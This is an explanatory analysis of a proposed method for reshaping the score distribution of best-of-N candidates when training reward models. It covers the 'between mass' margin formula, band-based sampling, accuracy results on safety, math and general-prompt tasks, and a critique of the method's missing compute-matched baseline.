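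Pukdee and colleagues propose changing how candidates' scores are distributed before choosing the best of N. They define the between mass of two responses as the share of candidates that score between them. If the better response is at percentile $F(y)$ and the worse one at $F(y')$, the between mass is $F(y) - F(y')$. When the rejected response is an independent random one and no single response has much probability, the learned reward margin is

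$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

More candidates between the two responses generally move their percentiles apart and widen this margin.

In their experiments, Pukdee and colleagues sample responses until they have accepted four candidates. They accept each new response with probability 0.2, whatever its score. Otherwise, they check whether its score falls in a chosen band that contains 30% of the policy's responses. They then accept it only if it is inside the band when they want more candidates from there, or only if it is outside when they want fewer.

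The effect on two responses at the edges of the middle band, at the 35th and 65th percentiles, follows from the formula.

| Change to the middle band | Between mass | Learned probability that the better response wins, N = 4 | Average responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 87% | 4 |
| Candidates added | 68% | 99% | 9.1 |
| Candidates removed | 8% | 62% | 5.3 |

Adding candidates makes this pair easier to rank but narrows the margin between many other pairs, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend choosing the band based on which comparisons matter. They trained reward models on 512 pairs from each modified distribution and averaged accuracy over ten runs. Each pair consisted of the best of four candidates and one of the other three, chosen at random.

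| Task | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Adding low scorers | Adding high scorers; removing low scorers |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Removing middle scorers | Adding high scorers |
| General prompts (UltraFeedback) | Removing middle-to-high scorers | Adding middle-to-high scorers |

They interpret all three results as support for between mass. For safety, low-scoring but not dangerous responses should help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. For mathematics, the policy's responses already scored about as high as the correct answers in the test, so adding more high-scoring responses did not help separate correct answers from lower-scoring wrong ones. For general prompts, they argue that spreading candidates over a wide range of quality is better.

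However, the margin formula doesn't explain the safety result. Adding candidates to the lowest 30% multiplies the percentiles of any two responses in that band by the same number. The probability mass between them rises, but the ratio in the formula stays the same, and so does the learned margin. If the better response is above the band, the margin shrinks. The benefit may instead come from more comparisons between poor responses, which are closer to those in the safety test.

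Pukdee and colleagues did not compare this method with a larger N using the same amount of sampling. Obtaining four candidates in a band takes about nine responses. By the same formula, nine ordinary candidates would also give a 99% learned probability for the pair at the 35th and 65th percentiles, and would widen every other margin. Filtering would then be worthwhile only if it supplied more useful comparisons. It also requires estimating each prompt's score distribution, which may take more samples. Like their other experiments, these tests measure only the accuracy of reward models.
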